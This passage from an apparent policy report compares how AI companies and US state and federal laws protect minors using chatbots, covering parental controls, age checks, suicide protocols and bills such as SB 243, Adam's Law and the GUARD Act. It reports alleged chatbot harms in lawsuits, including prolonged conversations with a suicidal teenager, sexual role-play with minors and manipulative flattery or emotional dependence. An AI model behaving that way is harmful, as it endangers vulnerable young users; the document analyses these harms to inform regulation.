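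This is a defensible compromise between a teenager's privacy and a parent's need to know, but it has gaps. The eating disorder alerts do not cover Work or Codex (ChatGPT's modes for longer tasks and programming), and the newer violence alerts do not cover voice conversations. OpenAI cautions that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns.

The larger weakness is that either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent when a teenager does so, but the parent's settings and alerts stop working. A teenager who wants to hide suicidal thoughts from their parents can therefore turn off these alerts, and the parents would learn only that the accounts had been unlinked. The automatic teen mode would stay on, which is a good reason for OpenAI to put its most important protections there.

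### Character.AI

Before Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, it tried several milder measures. In October 2024 it introduced changes to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* described more safeguards that the company set out later. Conversations that touched on suicide or self-harm would bring up a link to a suicide prevention line, and users of every age would get a reminder after an hour of talking to a chatbot.

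Parental Insights followed in March 2025. It let users under 18 email a parent a weekly report on their activity that included none of their conversations (Waters, 2025, *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns*). A parent in Megan Garcia's position would have received a report only if her child had chosen to send one.

Character.AI explained its decision to go further by citing news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). If long, unscripted conversation with an artificial friend is itself the risk, filters and weekly reports cannot remove it. The company called its decision more conservative than those of its peers. The decision took away the feature that roughly two million people had come for, since about 10% of Character.AI's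 20 million users were under 18.

The phase-out began in the United States on 24 November 2025. In place of chat, the company offered Stories, in which a user chooses how the characters and the plot develop, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that teenagers can also make videos and streams with the characters, and that parents can still see reports on activity and time spent. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families who have sued over chatbots, told Bloomberg Law that the company had talked about opening other kinds of entertainment to minors without explaining what that meant, Watwe reported in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*.

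The ban is stronger than any parental control because no parent has to act and no teenager can switch it off. It works only if Character.AI knows who is under 18. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, lists the minimum age as 16 and warned around the time of the change that Character.AI relied on the birth dates users gave. Character.AI announced that it would combine its own age-estimation model with outside tools such as Persona.

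### Meta AI

Meta has changed course more than once. It offers an assistant, Meta AI, in Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and a separate app. It has also offered *AI characters*, chatbots with different personalities that users create with Meta's tools. Most of the controversy has been about these characters, which resemble Character.AI's product.

In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced controls for the following year that would let parents block individual characters, turn off one-on-one chats with all characters, and see which topics their teenager was discussing. At the time, teenagers could talk to a limited group of characters about subjects such as sports and hobbies. Parents could already limit a teenager's total time on an app, including time spent with AI, to as little as 15 minutes a day.

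Meta withdrew the characters from teenagers before parents could block them. On 23 January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access worldwide while it built a new version. The pause would also cover people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers, based on its age-prediction system. In mid-2026 teenagers could still chat only with the assistant, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. The restriction applies without any action by parents, but Meta has called it temporary and promised a version of the characters for teenagers.

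Since April 2026, parents who use supervision on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram have been able to see a list of up to ten topics their teenager asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. The teenager can see the same list, and parents cannot see the messages or replies. Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains that a topic appears even if the assistant declined to answer. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the stand-alone app gained the same feature on 5 October.

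The topics are very broad. A question about how to help a friend whose brothers ignore him appears as "Relationships", a label that also covers romantic couples and the user's interactions with AI. When a prompt matches one sub-topic, Meta lists all the sub-topics under that heading. A parent who sees "Health and Well-being" therefore cannot tell whether the teenager asked about a sprained ankle or about drugs. The list is of little use except to start a conversation, which is how Meta recommends using it, and Meta supplies questions for parents to ask.

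The alerts Meta introduced in July 2026 are more precise. If a teenager's chat suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm, Meta tells the supervising parent and includes advice on how to raise the subject. An AI system picks out the conversations, and a person reviews each one before Meta sends an alert. Meta sends the alert even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that it will sometimes worry parents for no reason. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. It was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenage user seemed to be at imminent risk.

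Teenagers whose parents don't supervise their accounts still get Meta's default content setting, which is inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. The assistant is meant to refuse sexual or romantic conversation and direct teenagers who mention suicide to a helpline. Parents can also choose a stricter setting, Limited Content, under which the assistant declines a wider range of prompts. However, only supervising parents receive the topics and alerts. Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it doesn't give the number, so the increase could be from a very small base.

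### Gemini

Google allows younger users than its competitors do. In April 2025 it told parents that children under 13 with accounts on Family Link, its parental supervision service, would soon be able to use Gemini for homework, questions and making up stories. In its email, Google asked parents to remind their child that "Gemini isn't human", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025).

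Google requires a parent to turn on Gemini before a child under 13 can use it with a supervised account. It emails the parent when the child first opens Gemini, and the parent can turn it off again at any time. Of all the controls here, this is the closest to real parental consent, because the child has no access until the parent agrees.

Google's supervision is also harder for a child to escape than ChatGPT's. According to Google's instructions, if a parent has added supervision to a child's existing account, the parent must sign in or enter an access code to stop it. A child would need the parent's details to do this.

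Google has added content safeguards for all users under 18, and nobody can turn them off. Google's *6 takeaways from our “Growing Up in the Digital Age” Summit* says Gemini should avoid acting like a companion, claiming to be human or using language that simulates intimacy. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* adds bans on claiming to be sentient, simulating a romantic relationship and flirting. These safeguards address emotional dependence directly, and they apply without a parent having to switch them on. EMARKETER's *Google rolls out Gemini mental health features* reported in 2026 that Google also trains Gemini not to validate urges to self-harm.

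Google's protections, like OpenAI's, depend on identifying minors. Google has begun using age assurance in the United States to distinguish users under 18 from adults, after introducing it in other countries. *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* explained that Google planned to watch the results before extending age assurance further.

### Claude

Anthropic excludes minors from its Claude app and requires users to confirm that they are 18 or older when they create an account. The company said in December 2025 that automated classifiers flag conversations in which a user mentions being under 18, and that it disables the account if a review confirms the user is a minor. It said it was also developing a way to detect less obvious signs that a user is underage.

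Under this policy, Anthropic doesn't have to design a product for teenagers, and parents have nothing to set up. But teenagers have more reason to hide their age from Anthropic than from OpenAI, because a 16-year-old whom Anthropic identifies loses the account, while OpenAI adds more filters. Teenagers who go undetected are using a product meant for adults, and no linked parent will receive an alert.

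### How voluntary these steps were

Companies present most of these features as their own initiatives, and no law specifically required many of them. But several of the most important ones closely followed outside pressure. Character.AI introduced its October 2024 changes on the day Garcia sued it, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. OpenAI released its parental controls in September 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued it.

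That September the FTC also opened a study of companion chatbots. It asked companies about safety testing, age restrictions, minors' access to companion features and the use of personal information, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* (2026). Meta announced its planned controls on 17 October. On 28 October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to keep minors off AI companions, and Character.AI announced its ban the next day.

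Meta was also responding to criticism of its own conduct. Reuters had reported examples from internal rules that allowed its chatbots to comment on children's attractiveness. Meta told Fortune (2025) that the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta then promised its chatbots would avoid simulating sexual attraction with minors and would refer them to experts on self-harm. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that the pause on AI characters came days before a trial in New Mexico over the company's platforms. Meta disclosed the pause in an update to an old blog post.

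Timing alone doesn't prove that a lawsuit or an inquiry caused a change, since companies may plan a feature for months before they announce it. The evidence is stronger for Character.AI, which named regulators' questions among its reasons. State law also now leaves fewer protections up to companies. Since January 2026, California has required the companion chatbots its law covers to remind minors that they are talking to AI and should take breaks.

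Some of Meta's newest commitments go well beyond self-regulation. On 26 August 2026, eight days after a trial began in a California federal court, 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement of claims that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by minors. Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent could lift either, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta would also have to improve its supervision tools, detect minors more reliably and accept an independent auditor. The case is about social media, but Meta has counted time spent with its AI in an app towards that app's limits, so the two hours should include conversations with Meta AI on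 Instagram. The announcement does not mention the stand-alone Meta AI app.

The settlement also points to a weakness in leaving protection to each company. Teenagers can move to whichever service restricts them least, so a company that acts alone may lose users without making them much safer. If other social media platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall from two hours to one and its night block will grow longer. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to join it, arguing that the protections would be "truly effective" only if they did. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, hoped that its ban would raise the bar "for everybody else", but competitors did not have to follow. An industry standard like the one ITIF favours could reduce the problem if enough companies joined it. However, they could also leave it, whereas Meta could not drop its two-hour limit on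 its own once a court had approved the settlement.

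## The case for state law

Unlike a voluntary safeguard, a statute binds a company until lawmakers repeal it or a court strikes it down. States passed the first statutes on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, both before Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act. Twelve states had such laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), while Congress had passed none.

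### What the states claim

The usual defence of these laws is urgency. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, said a national rule would be better because it would be consistent, "but we can't wait", according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Her argument would be much weaker if Congress passed a good law.

The states' lead is also smaller than it looks from the number of laws. When Tobey and colleagues wrote, only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to start in 2027. If Congress had enacted the CHATBOT Act on the day Cruz introduced it, its duties would have taken effect in April 2027, the same year as most of the state laws.

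States can also try different rules at the same time. California has chosen default settings that only a parent can change, New York bans certain chatbot behaviour outright, and Connecticut restricts which companions a company may offer minors at all. A bad rule then does harm in only one state, and other legislatures can learn from it. PYMNTS calls the states "policy laboratories", but they have produced few results so far. The first reports California requires from companies are not due until July 2027. Companies could also prevent a comparison by applying the strictest state's rules everywhere, which may be cheaper than running a different chatbot in each state.

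The states' third advantage is that they can let families sue, which neither COPPA nor the introduced text of the CHATBOT Act does. California has done this twice, while New York relies on its attorney general for enforcement. Under New Hampshire's HB 143, in force since January 2026, a chatbot provider may be liable for endangering a child if its system knowingly encourages conduct such as self-harm, violence or substance use. The law also gives the people affected a right to sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). It is unclear how a court would decide that a chatbot had done something "knowingly".

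By November 2026 Gluck and Fryc had counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, up from 98 in 34 states earlier in the year. PYMNTS cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of 464 bills since 2025, but that includes bills on AI in areas such as healthcare. Many proposals fail. Arizona's governor vetoed one in 2026, and others stalled in Utah, Maryland and Oklahoma. Both parties have sponsored successful bills, Republicans in Georgia and Nebraska and Democrats in California and Washington.

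### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what its maker intends, it plausibly covers ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Character.AI.

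The law exempts bots that people use only for customer service or the other narrow purposes that the CHATBOT Act also excludes. A general-purpose assistant would have trouble qualifying, since people also use it for many other things. The law also exempts video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and voice-controlled speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions.

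Companies owe some duties to users of any age. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the company must clearly notify users that it is not. The company must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

A user whom the company "knows" to be a minor gets three further protections. The company must:

- disclose that the user is talking to AI;
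- by default, remind the user at least every three hours of a continuing conversation to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

SB 243's protections for minors are weak. The law doesn't require a reminder for a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and three-quarter hours every evening. Its limit on sexual content covers images and direct suggestions, so it would probably not have covered much of the written romantic role-play that Megan Garcia described in her lawsuit. The law also doesn't define "knows" or require any age check.

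The suicide protocol is stronger because no company may let a companion chatbot engage with users without one. The company must maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details on its website. The protocol must include referring a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. SB 243 does not require the company to contact a parent or end the conversation. A company could therefore refer users as required and still face the Raine family's complaint that the conversations continued.

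From 1 July 2027, companies must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention on the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports must not include personal information about users, and the office will publish the data. The totals will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that more users are in distress, that the company has become better at detecting distress, or that it has begun to refer people who don't need help.

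Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages. The damages are the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum helps families because emotional harm is hard to price, and being able to recover legal fees makes it easier to find a lawyer. However, the law doesn't explain how to count violations. The minimum for 40 missed break reminders would be $40,000 if each counts separately, but $1,000 if they count as one continuing failure.

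### From a veto to Adam's Law

SB 243 was the milder of two chatbot bills that reached Newsom in 2025. He vetoed the other, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, because he feared it would effectively ban minors from using the technology. In his veto message, quoted in a legislative analysis of AB 1064, he called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent" and promised to work on another bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

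Bauer-Kahan wrote the new bill with Assemblymember Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243. They had matching versions in both chambers until 30 August 2026, when Padilla had the Assembly version set aside (LegiScan, *CA AB2023*, 2026). The legislature passed the Senate version, SB 1119, the next day, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Its official name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported it (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

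The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer relies on what a company knows about a user's age. A company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. To determine age, it must first use the system created by AB 1043, another bill by Wicks. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed AB 1043 among the technology bills Newsom signed alongside SB 243. It requires an app's developer to request the user's age bracket from the device's operating system or app store when someone downloads and launches the app. If that fails, the chatbot company must use a separate method in the state's Health and Safety Code.

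Age signals make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know a user was a minor. A company that has received an age bracket from a phone could not easily rely on a birth date that contradicts it. The signal might also count as one of the "objective circumstances" from which knowledge would be inferred under the CHATBOT Act. But it is only as reliable as the age recorded on the device, and a child who borrows a parent's phone may be identified as an adult.

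From 1 July 2027, any company that allows minors to use its companion chatbots must apply these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- one hour at most in a single continuous session;
- two hours a day in total across the company's chatbots;
- no push notifications;
- no use of past conversations in later ones, with looser rules from the age of 16.

The defaults stay in place if no parent links an account, so a teenager whose parents don't know about the account would still have a two-hour limit. ChatGPT's current controls do not cap total time. Companies must also promote the controls to parents and let them block a child under 16 altogether.

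Other duties don't depend on parents. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from behaving in 14 ways towards minors. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, using excessive flattery, encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. A company may not sell personal information from minors' chats or use it to target advertising at them. It must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. Large companies must have an independent child safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with under $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

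When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the bill requires it to do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the minor's, or give the minor a streamlined way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports that companies must alert parents to such threats, but a company could offer the crisis line without notifying a parent. If the company knows that a minor has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help a family that later went to court.

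Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over violations of most duties to minors, but on narrower terms than under SB 243. They must show actual harm, a purely emotional injury counts only if it amounts to serious distress, and there is no $1,000 minimum award.

SB 1119 appears to contain a timing mistake. It deletes SB 243's three protections for known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, which would therefore normally take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement protections don't begin until 1 July 2027. Unless another statute fills the gap, companies would have no specific duty under SB 243 to give minors break reminders in the first half of 2027. The suicide protocol and the notice for users who might be misled would remain in force.

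A company that excludes minors, as Anthropic does with Claude, avoids most of the requirements of Adam's Law. It must still establish users' ages and publish an outline of how it does so.

### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law applies to users of every age. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* makes it unlawful to provide an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though this is required no more than once a day, and at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. The attorney general enforces the law, and the fines help fund suicide prevention programmes, according to WSHU (2025), a public radio station.

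The second law applies only to minors and is far more ambitious. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, according to an announcement on the New York State Senate website.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes general-purpose assistants. Companies may not give minors any of twelve "unsafe" features. Some concern obvious dangers, such as promoting suicide, encouraging secrecy or producing sexually explicit material. Others concern ordinary habits of conversation, such as flattering a minor, presenting outputs as the chatbot's personal opinions, implying a personal or professional relationship, or asking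 unprompted questions about the minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response.

Applied literally, these rules could prohibit a good deal of harmless behaviour. A writing assistant that said it preferred a student's second draft might be expressing a personal opinion. A history exercise in which a chatbot played Abraham Lincoln could break the ban on posing as a human character. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reported that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The attorney general can write rules that could settle some of these cases.

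The memory restriction is the hardest to weigh. It bars a chatbot from using information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal matters that it learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would make it much harder for a companion chatbot to build intimacy by bringing up things a teenager had confided earlier. But if a girl disclosed an eating disorder on Monday, the chatbot apparently could not take it into account when she asked for a diet plan on Tuesday.

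The law also handles age awkwardly. Its definition of a covered minor includes only people the company actually knows to be under 18, but it forbids a company to provide the twelve features to anyone until the company has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a covered minor. In practice, a company must check ages or remove the features for everybody. It may take a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. They must normally delete the information straight after the check.

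The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from New York's main business lobby opposing an earlier version of the bill, called the age rules contradictory and argued that the bill would cover educational and research tools and effectively ban minors from using them. That prediction is too strong for the final text, since a company can keep serving minors if it removes the twelve features. But removing them reliably from a general-purpose assistant may be difficult, and a cautious company might prefer to turn teenagers away.

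Parents cannot permit a feature that New York has banned, and they cannot sue under the new law when a company provides one. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Interviewed by LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Gluck contrasted New York's broad prohibitions with California's combination of risk assessments, audits and parental controls.

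### The methods other states chose

Ten states passed their first companion chatbot laws in 2026. Hawaii's SB 3001 is already in force. The other nine take effect in 2027: Colorado's HB 1263, Connecticut's SB 5, Georgia's SB 540, Idaho's SB 1297, Iowa's SF 2417, Nebraska's LB 525, Oregon's SB 1546, Rhode Island's SB 2195 and Washington's HB 2225. The number grew quickly after mid-April, when Nebraska became the fourth state to enact a chatbot law that year, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

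Utah is not among the twelve. Its 2025 chatbot law, HB 452, concerns mental health chatbots. A broader bill failed there in 2026. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws of this narrower kind, including HB 452.

The table counts the methods used by the twelve states with companion laws, including the two that California and New York added in the autumn.

| Method | States | Example |
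|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | 12 | Washington |
| Protocol for suicide and self-harm | 12 | Oregon |
| Limits on manipulative design for minors | Up to 11 | New York |
| Parental controls | Up to 10 | California |
| Duty to estimate or establish age | 4 | Colorado |
| Restriction on offering companions to minors | 1 | Connecticut |

The two middle figures are upper limits because Tobey and colleagues did not count each duty separately. They found that ten of the twelve states, all but New York and Rhode Island, had special duties towards minors, and that these "generally" included limits on manipulation and tools for parents. SB 243 had neither, Adam's Law has both, and New York's new law restricts manipulative design without giving parents any controls.

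Washington goes furthest on disclosure. Companies there must prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states apply that rule only to minors. Gluck and Fryc also list hourly reminders for minors in Washington, Connecticut, Georgia and Hawaii, compared with every three hours in California. Since September 2025, Maine, which is outside the group of twelve, has forbidden using a chatbot in a way that might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is a person, unless there is a clear notice.

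If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a chatbot has provided crisis resources, Oregon requires the company to offer "additional intervention", designed using clinical best practices and expertise. Colorado and Georgia also require a way to escalate repeated or severe cases. These requirements address the facts alleged in *Raine* more closely than anything in SB 243 does.

Most of the twelve laws protect minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Colorado instead requires companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate it. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but only where it is proportionate to the risk that a minor could reach features that can produce sexually explicit content. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules on 11 August 2026. California and New York have since added their own age requirements.

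Connecticut's law is the closest to a ban. A company may not offer a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. Other states require only that companies take reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies. Connecticut's test is hard to meet because a chatbot can talk about almost anything, and a company unsure of meeting it has a good reason to exclude minors. Newsom's objection to AB 1064 would apply here too.

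The states also disagree about which chatbots to regulate. Most laws cover chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over time. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. A homework assistant could therefore fall under Nebraska's law but arguably not Oregon's. This difference is the strongest evidence for the industry's complaint that state laws form a patchwork. However, the twelve laws agree on disclosure and crisis referral, so a company could build those features once for the whole country.

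### Industry's part in the drafting

Chatbot companies have tried to shape these laws as well as oppose them. In an NPR investigation, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported that Google had helped to draft state bills while pushing for loopholes, and that technology companies were seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Helping to draft bills fits Google's stated support for good legislation, but seeking exemptions for its own products is harder to reconcile with that support.

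A law's definitions are an obvious place for such exemptions. A law limited to products marketed as companions would cover Character.AI but not Gemini or ChatGPT. SB 243 defines chatbots by what they are capable of, which makes it harder for companies to avoid coverage this way, and New York's new definition makes it almost impossible.

Critics think the industry has weakened remedies too. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, told the Associated Press that lawmakers had "heavily watered down" SB 243 under pressure from big technology companies, and called the result "basically a Nothing Burger", according to Newsday. OpenAI praised the law for setting clear guardrails. Steyer called New York's second law, which his organisation helped to develop, the strongest of its kind in the country.

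Lawmakers also softened Adam's Law as it moved through the legislature. They removed punitive damages for families, a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, and an annual public report by the attorney general on the audits, all of which appeared in earlier versions collected by CalMatters (2026). The drafts don't show who persuaded lawmakers to make these changes. Some of the changes may have been made to win broad support for the bill, which passed the Senate by 39 votes to none.

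### Enforcement so far

States have begun to take chatbot companies to court, but their most prominent cases rest on older laws. PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that Florida had become the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida alleged in part that a gunman had sought advice from ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to ABC News. A state without a chatbot statute can bring such a case, which weakens the claim that the new laws were necessary. But the new laws are more precise, so a prosecutor who can point to a missing crisis protocol or a two-hour limit that doesn't work has less to prove than one who must show that a whole product was unfair or deceptive.

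No court appears to have ruled yet on a claim under New York's first companion law or SB 243, so nobody knows how judges will interpret terms such as "social needs" or count violations.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to restrict some federal grants to states that had them. The White House said it would not target laws protecting children. By mid-June 2026 it had given no sign of suing any state over an AI law or withholding money, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, though Congress could override them.

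## The case for putting the duty on companies instead of parents

California's two-hour limit and New York's ban on certain features protect minors even when their parents don't know about the account. Several bills in Congress work similarly. Supporters of these bills think the CHATBOT Act leaves too much to parents, and that Congress should decide what companies may offer minors.

### What parental control asks of parents

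Parents can supervise only the accounts they know about, and many, like Megan Garcia, do not know what their children are using. The CHATBOT Act's consent rule partly addresses this problem, because a company would have to contact a parent before a teenager could open an account. But a parent who agrees to a homework assistant in September may not know in January that the teenager confides in it every night. The record of conversations would help only if the parent had opened a family account and kept reading it.

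Relying on parental supervision gives the least protection to children whose parents can't supervise their chatbot use or are abusive. A parent may be ill, work nights, or read too little English to follow the conversations. ArcaMax reported that critics of earlier House proposals on parental controls and app-store age checks raised the problem of abusive households.

Supporters of company duties also argue that the risk comes from the product. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, contends in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids’ Online Safety Right* that chatbots can make children emotionally dependent by remembering conversations, collecting intimate information and simulating relationships over time. Even Sen. Curtis, who sponsors the CHATBOT Act, spoke of "empowering parents without leaving them on their own" in a statement from his office.

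The argument is most convincing for features that few informed parents would want, such as a badge for talking to a chatbot every day. The CHATBOT Act would already switch badges off by default, which leaves the question of whether parents should be able to switch them back on. The argument is less convincing for a useful feature such as memory, which a parent might reasonably want.

### The GUARD Act

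The strictest of the bills is the GUARD Act (S. 3062), by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would bar minors from AI companions, even with a parent's consent. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously at the end of April 2026, within days of the CHATBOT Act's introduction. Cruz voted for it, the Miami Herald reported. Supporting both bills is consistent, since Congress could ban companions for minors and give parents control over other chatbots.

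The committee reported the bill with a substitute for its entire text. The table compares the original, in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), with Hawley's substitute, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026).

| Provision | Original text | Hawley's substitute |
|---|---|---|
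| Who must open an account and prove their age | Users of any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of a conversation |
| Sexual content offence | Covers a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting minors | Covers a chatbot that engages minors in sexual content or shows it to them |
| Suicide offence | Covers a chatbot that encourages, promotes or coerces suicide | Covers a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to commit suicide |
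| Maximum fine for either offence | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both offences apply to all chatbots, and both require that the company knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it.

Under the substitute, a company could check age with an identity document, with bank, app store or operating system records based on one, or with any other commercially reasonable method. A stated birth date would not be enough. When the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until they verified that its holder was an adult. They would also have to repeat the checks periodically. The U.S. attorney general could seek up to $250,000 for each violation of these duties. State attorneys general could seek only court orders, and the bill gives parents no right to sue.

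Roll Call reported that Hawley called the bill a "targeted, tailored effort". The substitute is narrower, since an adult who used a chatbot only for spreadsheets would no longer have to prove their age. How much narrower depends on what counts as a companion. The substitute covers a chatbot that keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity, which describes Character.AI's products. It also covers one that "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". Either kind is covered only if it also simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction.

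A teenager who tells ChatGPT about a break-up and gets a sympathetic reply has arguably had such an interaction. If a court agreed, OpenAI would have to verify every user's age and exclude minors, or make ChatGPT noticeably colder. Whether the ban would have kept Adam Raine off ChatGPT depends on the same question. The suicide offence might not have helped in a case like his, because a chatbot that discussed methods without urging a teenager to use them could fall outside the new wording. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, voted for the bill but told colleagues he still had questions about it.

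### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Ed Markey's bill (S. 4199) would let minors keep using chatbots but change what companies could build for them. The substitute he took into the August markup, the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act*, would forbid companies to give a known minor:

- rewards or badges for frequent or long use;
- notifications, other than the required notice that the chatbot is AI;
- messages the chatbot sends unprompted;
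- typing bubbles and other signals that imitate a person at the other end.

The CHATBOT Act also covers most of these features, but it would let a parent with a family account allow them, which nobody could do under Markey's bill.

The bill also bans all advertising to minors in chatbots, while the CHATBOT Act as introduced bans only targeted advertising. A company could not have its chatbot recommend a product because the seller had paid. It also could not build a profile of a minor's personality, or train its models on a minor's data except to find and fix safety risks.

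The memory limit would let a chatbot use a minor's personal data only if it had collected the data in the current session. A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after it began, whichever came first, and messages from the chatbot would not extend it. A minor who wrote on Monday evening and returned on Wednesday would therefore start a new session. The limit is broader than New York's because Markey's definition of personal data includes anything the user types that can be linked to them. A chatbot might also be unable to use a record of which French verbs a student kept getting wrong in earlier sessions.

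This text let a parent, with verifiable consent, choose a longer session of up to 30 days. Casper's account of the markup instead described 30 days as the default.

Cruz's exchange with Cantwell over memory was about this cap. Cruz accepted that a default made sense but objected to a "one-size fits all" limit, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). Accounts of the outcome conflict. Casper wrote that Markey had defeated an amendment to remove the limit, but IAPP reports that Cruz's amendment passed 15 to 13 on party lines. The education news site K-12 Dive also reports that the committee let parents opt out of the 30-day cap. The amendment probably passed, since IAPP gives a vote count and K-12 Dive supports its account of the outcome.

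If the shorter default survived, the amendment barely weakens the case for company duties. A child whose parents knew nothing about the account would still have the strictest memory limit. The amendment removes protection from children whose parents approve unlimited memory without thinking hard about it. Markey tried to protect these children too, by requiring companies to warn parents that safeguards may weaken in long or highly personalised conversations. Cruz's own committee made a similar point about long conversations in its summary of the CHATBOT Act, which makes his opposition to any ceiling harder to defend.

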